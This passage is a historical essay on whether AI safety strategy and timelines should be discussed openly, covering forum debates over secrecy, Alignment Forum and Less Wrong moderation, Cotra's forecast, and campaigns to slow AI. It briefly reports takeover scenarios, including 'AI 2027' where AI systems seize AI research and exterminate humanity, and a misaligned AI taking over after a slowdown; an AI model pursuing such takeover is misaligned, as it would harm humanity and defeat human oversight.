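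She then gave reasons to suspect that people exaggerate how near AGI is. One is money. Henry Markram predicted in 2009 that his Human Brain Project would simulate a human brain by 2019, and it received 1.3 billion euros from the European Union, though by 2013 many considered it a failure. Another is fear of a rival. In 1982 the Japanese government began a ten-year project to build intelligent computers, and American companies and the Defense Department started large programmes in response. After the Japanese project disappointed, some American computer scientists told the *New York Times* privately that colleagues had perhaps overstated the threat to get government support.

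Taylor had heard people argue similarly in conversations about AI risk that somebody careless would soon build AGI, so careful people had to build it first and discuss strategy in private so that others wouldn't get the wrong ideas. She also reported that a well-regarded person in the field had discouraged her from writing about the technical arguments for short timelines, on the grounds that getting people to think them through might speed up AI.

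This anecdote is her most direct evidence about secrecy, and it is a single case. The historical cases show that people with something to gain have exaggerated before, but not how large the exaggeration was in 2019. Secrecy doesn't settle the question either. Someone with good but dangerous reasons would keep quiet, and so would someone with poor reasons who had convinced himself they were dangerous. If both are equally likely to keep quiet, their silence leaves an outsider as suspicious as before. The outsider also can't read the reasons, which is the usual way to tell the two apart.

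Taylor said that her evidence was highly suggestive but not proof, and that she was mostly describing unconscious bias. A commenter objected that "scam" was an unfair word for that, and said that most people they knew who argued for short timelines worked for nonprofits. That weakens the comparison with companies seeking investors, but nonprofits need donors, and donors have more reason to give now if AGI is close. An estimate of AGI by 2039 no longer sounds extreme, but that does not show that anyone's secret reasons in 2019 were good.

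### Reasons that nobody can state

Vaniver, a MIRI employee and an administrator of the forum who was writing in a personal capacity, agreed that technology executives probably exaggerated, but did not think this justified openly discussing the strategic side of a technology that could do harm. Vaniver argued that if someone expects AGI soon because technologies X and Y would work well together, saying so makes it more likely that somebody will combine them. Vaniver thought physicists had been sensible to keep quiet about whether nuclear weapons were possible, because even a physicist's opinion on the question drew on technical knowledge.

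Vaniver conceded that a researcher who told nobody about a plan to combine X and Y would never hear if somebody had already tried it and found that it didn't work. But a private conversation might reveal the failure just as well as a public one.

Vaniver wrote that the reasons for privacy could be private too. If someone has five reasons and can easily state three, stating those three gives readers a picture that looks complete but isn't, so it may be more honest to say only that the reasons add up to a case against publishing. When a commenter asked why anyone would need to keep such reasons private, Vaniver gave the example of a student who hopes to advise governments and worries that they will hold youthful opinions against her. Announcing that she wants to hide her views on a subject would reveal that she has something to hide.

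The example is believable, but the secrecy in it protects the student's career. Outsiders have less reason to respect that motive than a wish to avoid helping someone build a dangerous machine, and if they hear only that the reasons for secrecy add up, they don't know which kind they are being asked to respect.

The same commenter proposed a compromise. A researcher could publish a probability distribution for when AGI will arrive and say what share of it rests on technical reasons that will stay private. The rest would come from more general evidence, such as how often predictions of this sort have come true, and the researcher could publish that evidence in full. The commenter listed four costs of having no good public discussion of timelines:

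- safety researchers are more likely to be wrong about timelines, and so to work on the wrong things;
- everyone wastes effort reconstructing the same arguments and deciding whom to trust;
- people find it harder to coordinate, because they don't know what others know;
- the field loses credibility with outsiders, including other AI researchers.

A published probability distribution would also clear up a confusion that Vaniver had pointed out. Most people would act on a 5% chance of having Lyme disease, and someone may likewise spend nearly all their effort on the possibility that AGI arrives within ten years while considering it unlikely. Observers then wrongly assume that the person expects AGI within ten years.

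But publishing the number reveals something about the private reasons behind it. Suppose that the general evidence supports a 10% chance of AGI within 20 years, and that a respected researcher publishes this figure alongside a personal estimate of 50%. (Both figures are invented.) The private reasons must have raised the odds from 1:9 to 1:1, a factor of nine. Readers don't learn what X and Y are, but they learn that an expert has found something impressive that may be worth looking for.

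The commenter had an answer that partly covers this. Predictions about AI have a poor record, so the private reasoning is probably mistaken, and the less likely it is to be right, the less harm it can do. Let p be the chance that the reasoning is right, H the harm of spreading it if it is, and C the value of having somebody correct it if it isn't. Then publication is worthwhile if

(1 − p)C > pH

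If p is 10%, the researcher should publish unless the harm would be more than nine times the value of a correction. If p is 50%, the harm only has to exceed that value to justify secrecy. Vaniver agreed with this point in particular. It is a problem for anyone who defends secrecy by saying how convincing their reasons are, because people who overestimate p will also be too sure that they must keep quiet. The inequality leaves out that a mistaken argument can still draw people into building AI.

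The commenter's historical comparison is less persuasive. Two decades earlier, people had faced a similar choice over publishing the idea that an AI might rapidly improve itself, and the commenter thought they were clearly right to publish. Without their doing so, there might have been almost no research on AI safety, but some of the people the idea reached may have gone on to build AI, and nobody has worked out which effect was larger.

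### Alice, Bob and Carol

Taylor then put the burden of proof on those who wanted secrecy. She used "the public" to mean people who would be interested in the ideas if someone shared them, and said she was arguing "for transparency, not mass-marketing". In her view, anyone who keeps strategy private must think these people should have better beliefs about it, worse beliefs, or the ones they already have. If their beliefs should be better, strategy should be discussed publicly, because the good discussions will outweigh the harmful ones. Anyone who thinks their beliefs should be worse owes the public a good argument, and without one the public may reasonably conclude that this person is acting against its interests. She added that nations spy on one another partly because not knowing a rival's plans can itself start an arms race. She allowed that good public arguments for closing some topics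 might someday emerge, but thought they had not yet.

Her argument works best against ending open discussion of the whole subject, but it is too weak to rule out ending discussion of a single topic. If some discussions do good and others do harm, the best policy is to hold only the good ones, provided people can tell them apart beforehand.

The longest reply came from a commenter with no connection to any AI safety organisation. The commenter pointed out that "better beliefs are better" is an assumption one could make about nearly any subject, and that someone with specific knowledge could have good reason to reject it in a particular case. Suppose Alice, an AI researcher, believes a topic is dangerous, and that understanding why requires understanding the topic. She can't discuss it or explain why she won't. If outsiders assume she is lying or rationalising, she must either spread something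 harmful or accept undeserved damage to her reputation. The commenter also worried that this pressure might affect her research, since she might start avoiding ideas that she would later have to defend keeping secret, which would create the walls Soares had described.

Taylor called a claim "frankly absurd" if the person making it would not argue for it in the abstract. In her example, Alice could support her claim by pointing to historical cases or describing a hypothetical one without giving technical details. She could also share the information with Carol, whom both she and a doubter called Bob trust, and Carol could tell Bob how dangerous it is. If Alice refused to do any of this, Taylor thought she was very probably wrong and should lose some reputation for it. Taylor thought Alice was more likely to belong to a clique whose members valued being on the inside than to be selfish.

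Relying on Carol works well for Bob because she can find out whether Alice's reason exists and whether it is any good, and only one more person learns the secret. But this requires a colleague whom both Alice and Bob trust. Two researchers in a small field probably have such a colleague, whereas Alice and a stranger who has just heard of AI risk almost certainly don't. Even if Carol is reliable, she can only tell Bob that the topic is dangerous, so he still can't notice a mistake that she and Alice share.

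Taylor also moved too quickly from thinking Alice was probably wrong to dismissing the possibility that she was right. By Vaniver's reasoning about Lyme disease, a 5% chance that a topic is dangerous may be reason enough for Bob not to post about it if he has little to gain, even if he thinks less of Alice's judgement.

### Publishing the strategy and withholding the details

Alexey Turchin, who writes about risks to human survival, proposed on the Effective Altruism Forum that people discuss strategy openly but withhold technical details. He argued that a public list of dangers helps defenders more than attackers, because strategists need the full list to set priorities, while an attacker needs only the technical knowledge to carry out one of them. He would choose unsensational titles and privately ask a respected scientist about anything that looked risky. He also came up with the calculation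 in Nonlinear's notes that subtracts added risk from added preparedness.

A commenter who worked on biological risks doubted that the division would work. Sometimes the general idea is most of the danger, because realizing that a technology could be misused is harder than then working out how. Even pointing out that nobody is discussing how a technology could be misused invites people to look into it. The commenter preferred to tell only those who could act on the danger, and said that in biology they are usually few and easy to identify. This approach suits a vulnerability in a laboratory technique, which a few officials and scientists can fix, but is less suited to slowing AI development, because many companies and governments would have to take part and voters might have to support them.

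Turchin ran into the same difficulty as Alice. He wrote that proving one of his claims would require information that some people might consider hazardous. A reader asked how anyone could assess such a statement, since it could be used to argue for almost anything. Turchin replied that he had meant an article about several simultaneous pandemics, which he and some biologists had concluded was not hazardous, and he offered to send the reader a draft. The biologists played Carol's role, although Turchin had chosen them without asking the reader.

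In the timelines thread, Vaniver gave a different reason for doubting that strategy can be separated from detail. The United States justified the Space Shuttle by saying that it would save money, but the figures plainly didn't support this. Soviet officials assumed that the Americans were rational and must have a secret use for it, so they built a copy to be ready when the secret came out. Vaniver thought that if such a use had existed, the Soviets could probably have found it by asking themselves what the Americans knew that they didn't.

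This is a sound warning about plans. A research group that reorganises itself around the arrival of AGI in five years reveals something to its competitors, even if it never explains why. But the Americans had no secret use in mind. The Soviets spent a great deal of money copying a bad decision because they couldn't see the real reasons for it, and a frank account from Washington would have spared them the expense. The example therefore supports Taylor's remark about spies at least as well as it supports Vaniver. It is also a poor model of complete secrecy, because the Americans had announced both the plan and a justification that nobody could believe.

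MIRI's leaders later asked other organisations to attempt the division that Turchin proposed. *A challenge for AGI organizations*, a post by one of their colleagues, praises OpenAI for publishing its plan for making AI safe and challenges two other developers, Anthropic and DeepMind, to do the same "with sensitive parts fuzzed out". Because OpenAI had published its plan, Yudkowsky and Soares were able to dispute it. The plan relied on imperfectly aligned AI systems to help align later ones. They disagreed with it but still thought it very important that OpenAI had a plan and had said what it was. MIRI later turned to blunt public statements about the risk.

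### AI 2027

Detailed forecasts of the kind that worried people in 2019 are now public. In April 2025 a group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. In one of its two endings, the AI systems exterminate humanity. The group also published its supporting estimates and has since revised them publicly. The scenario covers strategy as well as dates, since its endings depend on whether the leading American company slows down while a Chinese rival is close behind.

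It reached people with power, including Vice President JD Vance, who told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read it. Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, and Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause.

Someone worried about attention hazards in 2019 might have predicted Vance's answer, but he might have said the same without reading the scenario, since American politicians were already worried about Chinese AI. His answer also shows that he knew a pause was an option and could name the main obstacle to it, which is more than a private document would have achieved.

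It is harder to say whether the forecast sped up AI development, though nobody has shown that it did. By 2025 the largest AI companies were openly trying to build AGI and spending enormous sums on it, so they could hardly have learned much from one more argument that AGI was close. The same argument might have mattered more in 2019, when fewer people believed it. Vaniver's fear was also specifically about a technical combination, X and Y, that nobody had yet tried, whereas "AI 2027" relies mainly on trends that any competitor could look up. Its publication is some evidence that people can discuss timelines and strategy in detail without giving instructions to AI developers, but it shows almost nothing about what would happen if somebody published X and Y.

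The scenario did run into an older problem: people drop qualifications when they retell things. Its title contains a year, which readers could easily take for a firm prediction. One team member later explained that the team had used a survey to help choose the title. In hindsight, this person thought that "What Superintelligence Looks Like", which has no date, was the only one of their own three favourite titles that would have been better.

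Some strategies need much less precision than these forecasts offer. Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, argues in *Enough about AI timelines* (2025) that most updates to timelines don't affect what anyone should do. She accepts that a good estimate can guide a person's own work, and she regards "AI 2027" as useful for outreach. But she wants an indefinite pause on developing the most advanced models whether AGI is three years away or fifteen, and thinks a plan that changes with every new forecast is probably too fragile to be worth pursuing. A campaigner with this view can explain her whole strategy to strangers without knowing anyone's secret reasons for expecting AGI soon.

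## Forums and drafts that limit who may write or pass on

People can publish only part of what they know, or let everyone read but only some people reply. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom considered partial publication for projects that build AI. He treated openness as several separate choices, because a project can be open about its code, safety methods, systems' abilities, or plans and goals.

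He worried most about sharing code, because if every developer can use the same algorithms, the leaders lose much of their advantage. He imagined a safety mechanism that takes six months to build and can't be added until the rest of the AI works. A developer nine months ahead of its rivals could stop and build it, but one only four months ahead would have to let a less careful rival overtake it while it did so.

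Developers can fool themselves about safety more easily than about capability, because they get plenty of objective feedback on what an AI can do and much less on whether it is safe. Outside critics therefore have more to correct in safety work. Openness about goals might also reassure competitors that they would share in the benefits, which would give them less reason to rush. Bostrom concluded that letting outsiders contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans and goals "appears desirable", even where releasing its code may not be, though he called the analysis preliminary.

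Bostrom's point about feedback applies at least as well to strategy, where Muehlhauser had expected to wait five years or more to learn whether a plan was working. But the outsiders Bostrom wanted for safety work were researchers from elsewhere, not people new to the subject. He gave two opinions on involving the general public and didn't choose between them. Technocrats might point to Europe's debates over genetically modified food and fear that wide discussion of AI would produce more anger than understanding. Supporters of direct democracy might answer that the decision is too important to leave to programmers, chief executives and government insiders.

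He also identified a drawback to starting open and closing later, as Nesov had proposed in 2012. A project that keeps the option of closing can't credibly promise to share advanced AI, and that promise was a main reason for being open. Partial openness works only if a project can reveal its plans but not its methods. Two years later, Vaniver doubted that this was possible.

### The Alignment Forum

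The AI Alignment Forum lets anyone read but restricts who can write. Less Wrong's team launched it in 2018 for AI alignment researchers. Its *Welcome & FAQ!* lists subjects ranging from technical models to "the strategic landscape", though early users mostly wanted technical work. When the team asked 34 of them how often they would like to see various kinds of post, new theoretical research averaged 4.4 out of 5. Typical forecasting of when general AI will arrive averaged 2.2, which meant a post every few months.

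The forum has about 50 to 100 members. Its rules date from August 2021, and the AI Alignment Forum still displayed them in 2026. Text moves between it and Less Wrong in three ways:

- Members can post and comment without review, and the software copies everything they write to Less Wrong.
- Anybody else can write on Less Wrong. If a member or an administrator likes the result, they can promote it to the Alignment Forum, and its author can then join the discussion of it there.
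- Non-members can also submit work directly to the Alignment Forum. It appears on Less Wrong at once, and reviewers decide within three days whether the Alignment Forum will take it. If they refuse, they must give at least a one-sentence explanation.

Everything on the Alignment Forum is also on Less Wrong, but not the other way round. Becoming a member of the Alignment Forum is much harder than getting a post published there. Administrators watch both sites and usually offer membership only after several members are excited about a person's work. Being a professional alignment researcher isn't enough to qualify.

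Before the direct submissions began, a researcher complained in *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* about the system. The researcher had applied three times and reached the team only through a personal connection. When a literature review they had co-written appeared on the forum, they couldn't answer comments on it.

An administrator apologised in the comments and called the last problem a bug, but defended the high bar. Members decide what other members see, so the team had to trust their judgement. Almost all the researchers the team consulted when setting up the forum had said they wouldn't take part in an open one, because discussion on open forums was so poor.

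The critic accepted a high bar for admission but wanted it to be visible, and warned that admitting people based on trust could look like "an old boys' club". The critic had found it easier to get a safety paper into an AI conference than to get a post onto the forum, and thought other AI researchers would react badly if they learned that their only way to contribute was to post on a site about rationality and hope somebody noticed. Muehlhauser had feared in 2011 that talking to outsiders would make his institute look crazy, but here shutting them out risked making the whole field look crazy. The administrator admitted that the link with Less Wrong risked some bad publicity, but doubted that the forum would have attracted enough participants without it.

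The new submission process addressed part of the complaint by letting people ask for a decision and get a reason. It also avoided a drawback the administrator had seen in ordinary review queues, where authors wait days without a response. Readers on Less Wrong can reply while the author waits for a decision.

The forum's advice to newcomers, which recommends four introductory series of posts, is out of date. One reader who took the list literally in late 2021 found the first series a confusing introduction and didn't immediately realise there was anything else important to read. Another later pointed out that the list had nothing on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. A team member agreed to change the list, but it still has the same four series.

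### Cotra's draft report

Ajeya Cotra published a forecast in September 2020 without restricting who could read or write, but she asked people to be careful how they passed it on. Cotra was a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder that probably had most of the money in the field. Her report estimated when "transformative" AI would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra (2020) linked to the full text, asked for feedback and wrote, "I'd prefer if people didn't share it widely in a low-bandwidth way", such as by posting just the key graphics on Facebook or Twitter.

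Her two reasons were that the conclusions didn't yet reflect Open Philanthropy's "institutional view" and that the report might contain errors. She had written most of it before July and hadn't worked in all the comments she had received since. A year earlier, people had told Taylor that the arguments for short timelines could help somebody build AI, but neither of these reasons involved that concern.

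The request makes sense because Cotra had concentrated on the structure of her model and said many of the numbers were still changing. A graphic on Twitter would mostly have shown the numbers, so the least settled part of the report would have spread most widely. The full report was much more useful to a critic. One enthusiastic commenter pointed out that someone who thought AI was limited by data rather than computing power could keep the model and put in their own assumptions.

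It is hard to say whether people respected the request, because nothing enforced it and nobody seems to have counted the posts that ignored it. When somebody copied *Draft report on AI timelines* to the Effective Altruism Forum that December, the copy included the request. In May 2021 Cotra discussed the model at length in an AXRP interview, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021). More than a hundred later posts and comments on Less Wrong and the Effective Altruism Forum link to *Draft report on AI timelines*, so their readers could at least find the caveats.

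A short version of Cotra's results did eventually circulate. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, summarized them in one sentence, giving a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. The essay covers the dispute over Cotra's method at length, but anyone could copy that sentence without the rest. That August, somebody published a post titled "Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040", a title that gives single years without a range or caveats.

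Neither of these clearly broke the request. The draft was more than a year old by then, and Cotra had said only that its conclusions weren't the institutional view "yet". She gave no date after which people could quote it freely. Her first concern was also hard to address with a request. Alexander noted that Open Philanthropy called the report informal, but also that it was 169 pages long and likely to affect millions of dollars in funding.

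Publication did bring criticism. Yudkowsky wrote a very long essay rejecting the method and arguing that AI would come sooner, and others replied at length. At Open Philanthropy, David Roodman had reviewed the draft in April 2020, before Cotra posted it, but *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors* announced only in September 2022 that his review was in the public folder. Outsiders therefore read the draft for two years without his review, one of the more informed critiques of it.

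### Newcomers to Less Wrong after 2023

Less Wrong tightened its rules in April 2023. Its traffic had doubled in a year, and public interest in AI was bringing in many people who had little other interest in the forum. In *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*, the team compared the site to a university, which teaches undergraduates but doesn't admit everyone who applies.

Anyone could still read the forum, but a newcomer's first post or comment now went to a moderator, who either approved or rejected it, usually with an explanation. Standard reasons for rejection included introductory material about AI and failure to address earlier discussion. Less Wrong's *Rejected Content Section* describes a public page that lists the rejected posts and comments so anyone can check the moderators' judgement.

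AI posts faced a higher standard simply because there were so many of them. One moderator advised people whose posts fell short to read for about 16 hours and think for about four before trying again. The team also expected contributors to know the principles in the forum's core readings, which run to more than half a million words, or over 33 hours of reading at 250 words a minute, although it told people they could start with a selection. In 2012, Muehlhauser had asked readers to prepare for his series, but he couldn't keep out those who didn't.

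The main argument for these limits is that they save time. Suppose 200 people each spend a minute on a bad post before voting it down. Together they lose more than three hours, while a moderator could have rejected the post in a few minutes. The drawback is that one or two people then make a judgement that 200 would otherwise have made, and the moderators admitted that they often disagreed with each other.

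*LW moderation* (2023) adds that the standard the team enforces depends on how many new people are arriving. That is reasonable for a small team, but it means newcomers find it hardest to be heard when the most people have become interested in AI.

The team knew it might be shutting out criticism, and wrote that there was "something sketchy" about rejecting it. A user asked the moderators to distinguish people who repeat a familiar argument, such as the claim that we could always unplug a dangerous computer, from people who challenge a basic assumption. A moderator thought the draft guidance already did this by asking newcomers to acknowledge what others had said. The user replied that someone with a good new argument shouldn't have to. That seems right, but a newcomer who hasn't read the old arguments can't easily tell whether theirs is new.

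One user who looked through the rejected posts found an article in Chinese, a video message for Yudkowsky and a post from somebody who heard voices at night, and came away with more respect for the moderators. The user also found ordinary beginners' questions, and thought that an occasional one gave regulars a chance to rethink the basics, but that too many would go unanswered.

By 2026 moderators also had to deal with newcomers who used AI to write their posts. Rules that Less Wrong announced that March require writers to put any text a language model has written or substantially edited in a labelled block, and software rejects posts that score too high on an automatic detector. The team says that readers want to know what the writer believes, and that a writer may be unable to defend a sentence that came from a machine. First-time writers may not use any AI-generated text. The standard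 for newcomers otherwise stayed the same, and in *A Letter to the Editor* one of them was surprised at how many posts the moderators had turned down.

The rules for established users changed more. The team admitted that it had enforced its previous policy on AI writing fairly consistently against newcomers and "very inconsistently" against everyone else. It now runs the same detector on both groups' writing.

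### Correction, recruitment and leakage

| Arrangement | Error correction | Recruitment | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's partial openness | Outsiders can criticise safety work and plans, but not code | Outside researchers can join the safety work | Plans may reveal something about the code |
| Alignment Forum | Anyone can object on Less Wrong, but members may not notice | Newcomers can learn from everything and wait for promotion | Anyone can read and quote the posts |
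| Cotra's draft | Anyone could examine the whole model | Anyone could try the model with their own numbers | People could shorten the results, and later did |
| Less Wrong since 2023 | Moderators screen a newcomer's first objection | Some people will give up after a rejection | Anyone can read and quote the posts |

Only Bostrom's proposal keeps any information from readers. The two forums save their regulars' time, and Cotra's request protected the accuracy of what people passed on. None of these three could have stopped a dangerous idea from spreading, though the private forum that Dai proposed in 2019 could have.

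An objection to the two public forums is that members tend to approve people like themselves. The Alignment Forum admits people largely because its members are excited about their work, and members who share a mistaken assumption will probably find work that relies on it more exciting than work that rejects it.

How much this matters depends on how many members read each candidate's work. Suppose a candidate needs three excited members, and each member who reads the work is excited by 20% of good candidates who share the group's assumptions and 10% of equally good dissenters. These figures are again invented, and they assume that members judge independently. If only three members read each candidate's work, 0.8% of the conventional candidates get in and 0.1% of the dissenters, which turns a two-to-one preference into eight to one. If fifty members read it, nearly all the conventional candidates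 get in, but so do 89% of the dissenters. The remedy is therefore to have more members read unfamiliar work, which takes up the time that a closed forum is supposed to save.

Dissenters who don't become members can still publish on Less Wrong, and a single member can promote a post, but they have less influence over the rules. When users discussed the site's 2023 changes, somebody suggested adopting an existing post on good discussion as guidance for newcomers. A long-standing user objected that the post's author had banned an unusual number of critics from commenting on it, and that nobody should trust rules that their strongest opponents couldn't discuss. Another user replied that the bans didn't show that the rules were bad. The moderators agreed that everyone should be able to comment on any official version, but one of them added that "the process here will not be democratic".

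## Slowing AI down, from an avoided subject to public letters, 2022 to 2026

Until about 2022, many of the people most worried about AI seldom discussed trying to slow its development, though the idea is obvious and no moderator stopped them. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote that the question he got most often on his AI safety posts was why the movement didn't oppose AI companies more. He answered it in 2022 in *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten.

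### Alexander's case for leaving the companies alone

Alexander thought AI was like an imaginary "fossil fuel community" in which people from oil companies and environmental activists all went to the same parties. Two of the biggest safety teams worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, the two biggest developers of advanced AI. People worried about safety had helped found both companies and Anthropic.

He saw several reasons not to turn against them:

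- A campaign to shame AI companies would mostly slow the ones capable of shame, and hand the lead to companies such as Facebook that cared less about safety.
- American regulation would not bind China.
- The companies paid for safety research and gave their safety teams access to the latest models, and they might stop.
- Most AI researchers were neutral or friendly towards safety work, but might come to see its supporters as Texas oilmen see environmentalists.

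He summed up the choice as getting superintelligence from OpenAI in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048, using dates he had made up. He admitted that a delay of thirty years instead of four might give researchers time to transform AI safety technology.

The points about Facebook and China are reasons to expect a slowdown to go badly. The worries about losing access and goodwill are about how other people would react to the attempt, and they could also discourage someone from raising the idea. They didn't discourage Alexander, who used a public blog to weigh "betraying" the companies. But when he asked people in AI policy what the plan was, some told him "Maybe the plan is a secret." An outsider couldn't tell whether they had considered a slowdown and rejected it or never considered it.

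### Grace on whether slowing could work

Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, replied to Alexander and others that December in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022). She used "slowing down" to cover reducing the general speed of progress, moving effort from dangerous work to safer work, and halting some kinds of work until people are confident that the work is safe. She tentatively favoured trying to slow AI down, but mainly argued that people should think about it. She had noticed that people took on the huge difficulties of technical safety work with enthusiasm but gave up on coordination almost at once.

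Her longest answer is to the fear of losing a race. In a simple arms race between two sides, building weapons costs one unit, and a side that has more weapons takes ten units from the other. Building is always the better choice. She then supposed that if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance of a disaster in which both sides lose ten units. One side's average results are then:

| Your choice | The other side holds off | The other side builds |
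|---|---|---|
| Hold off | 0 | −10 |
| Build | −1 | −6 |

Now it is best to do whatever the other side does. Her payoffs also show how high the risk must be to change the game. If p is the chance of disaster, then

building alone = 9 − 20p

building when both build = −1 − 10p

If the other side holds off, holding off yields 0 and is the better reply whenever p is above 45%. If the other side builds, holding off yields −10 and is better only when p is above 90%. Below 45% this is an ordinary arms race, and above 90% nobody should build. Grace stressed that she invented the payoffs, so the real thresholds would be different.

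The game assumes that both sides agree on p. Suppose one side puts it at 60% and the other at 10%. The second side will build whatever the first does. The first would prefer that neither built, but once the second is building, the first does better by building too. To avoid this outcome, the first side has to raise the second's estimate, which requires talking to them about the risk. If real developers are in a similar position, keeping quiet about the danger helps keep the race going.

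Grace also built a more detailed model and used it to find a case that seems to favor racing. In this case, unaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, the rival spends nothing on safety, and a player who spends everything on safety cannot finish first. That player should still spend everything on safety, because the model assumes that half the benefit of that spending reaches the rival. Grace called her models flawed and their results sensitive to the numbers. This result would presumably change if the rival ignored other people's safety research.

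She answered those who thought coordination was hopeless by listing valuable technologies that people had held back out of caution, including nuclear energy and human cloning. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. She added that coordination often needs no treaty. Hardly anybody eats sand, because there is little to gain by it, and good information might be enough to stop people building AI if building it were as bad for the builders. This works only if the builders believe AI is bad for them, and people who expect to make a fortune from it are harder to convince.

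Others had told her that a slowdown would delay AI by only a couple of years. She answered that one year gives the world eight billion more person-years, only a tiny part of which needs to be useful, and that opinion can change fast, as it did about the coronavirus in February 2020. She was not worried about ignorant regulators either, since obstructing something takes much less understanding than making it run well. But such regulators could also obstruct safety research, and one later critic expected American regulation to do so.

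### Grace on why people kept quiet

Grace agreed with another writer that there had been a "quasi-taboo" on the subject of slowing AI down. Some of the reasons she heard for avoiding it would apply even if slowing AI were a good idea.

The main objection to pushing for a slowdown was that AI researchers would feel betrayed. Steven Byrnes, whom Grace quotes, expected them to see safety advocates as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever". Some people called pushing for a slowdown "defection". Grace replied that AI researchers don't want to destroy the world either, and that the median researcher in surveys put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 5–10%. She also argued that researchers have no right to endanger everybody, so asking them to be careful takes nothing from them. She thought safety advocates who feared retaliation from the companies should say "we might get punished"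 instead of talking as if they would be acting dishonourably.

She also pointed out that only friends can betray a friendship, so people outside the AI safety community could campaign for a slowdown without betraying anyone. But they can't campaign for an idea nobody has explained to them, so this answer works only if somebody has discussed strategy with them first.

People also worried about looking extreme. Grace suspected that they heard "slow down AI", thought of sabotage or terrorism, and dropped the subject. She offered less dramatic examples, such as persuading funders, getting companies to agree in advance when they would pause, and restricting the supply of computing power. She didn't accept that slowing AI down meant opposing technology in general, and compared refusing dangerous AI to refusing radioactive toothpaste.

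The association with violence has since become harder to dismiss. In April 2026 somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, the 20-year-old arrested by police had reportedly posted 34 messages in the public chat of PauseAI, a campaign group that condemned the attack. The same article argues that decades of climate activism haven't produced the violence one would expect if warnings of catastrophe reliably radicalised people, and that political organising gives angry people something better to do. A single attack can't settle whether public alarm leads to violence, but Grace's toothpaste example doesn't address that risk.

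People also doubted that outsiders could follow the argument. Grace couldn't remember ever having trouble discussing AI risk with strangers. A make-up artist gave her a long rant about advanced AI, and a driver in Santiago showed her the book about the future that he was reading. But one of her readers reported that friends and family "think I'm crazy".

Other motives were more personal. Some people felt uncomfortable obstructing other people's projects, and some hoped that advanced AI would arrive in time to extend their own lives. Neither motive justifies keeping the public uninformed, though either could make other reasons for silence seem better than they are.

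One reader agreed with Grace's particular arguments but still opposed slowing AI, and quoted two objections from another critic. The first is that computer chips and methods would keep improving during a slowdown, so a misaligned AI built afterwards could take over more easily. The second is that public pressure might lead to limits on companies that say they are building AGI, which tend to have safety teams, but not on those that say they are only building powerful tools. The first objection is weaker against a slowdown that also restricts chips. The second is a reason to be wary of a public campaign in particular, because campaigners don't control how lawmakers use the support it creates.

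### The pause letter of March 2023

Three months later, in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 about a week earlier. The signers included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in AI, as well as Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Elon Musk. Musk announced his own AI company that July. More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter.

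AI researchers disagreed in public about the letter calling for a pause. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, rejected the idea. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors, who had written about the harms of language models, objected that the letter drew attention away from damage AI was already doing. Altman thought the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed.

No leading developer stopped training because of the letter, and no government ordered a pause. Several members of the European Parliament who were working on the EU's AI law responded by calling for an international summit. Britain held one in November, where 28 countries and the EU acknowledged that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. The letter may have contributed little to the summit, because ChatGPT had been drawing politicians' attention to AI since the previous winter.

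The letter does not seem to have alienated AI companies or researchers, as some had feared. Two months later, the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, which they would have been unlikely to do if their companies had broken with the safety movement. In the autumn, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, and about 70% wanted society to give AI safety research more priority, almost exactly the same share as in the summer before the letter. The researchers were divided over whether faster or slower progress would be better.

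If the letter had turned researchers against safety work, that 70% should have been lower. GPT-4 may have alarmed researchers while the letter annoyed them, and the effects may have cancelled out. The survey also asked about safety research, not about the people campaigning for a pause. Still, nothing in it resembles the case of the Texas oilmen.

Later proposals included both stronger and milder measures. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe and the public supported it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported over 50,000 signers. Alexander, who had called China "the biggest problem" in 2022, later argued that safety rules would not make America fall behind. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* summarises him as saying that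 the United States had about ten times China's computing power and that safety rules would add at most 1–2% to the cost of training. On those figures, the rules would reduce America's lead from 10 times to about 9.8 times. This is compatible with his earlier view, because rules that add so little to the cost would not slow AI down much.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to back international work on "technical and governance tools" for controlling how fast automated AI development advances. The signers at launch included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The Next Web reported 1,134 signers at launch in *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, later quoted a total of 1,324.

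OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped word it and that he had talked to White House officials about the need to slow AI. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) observes that company founders and chief scientists were now championing a campaign once led by sceptics and academics.

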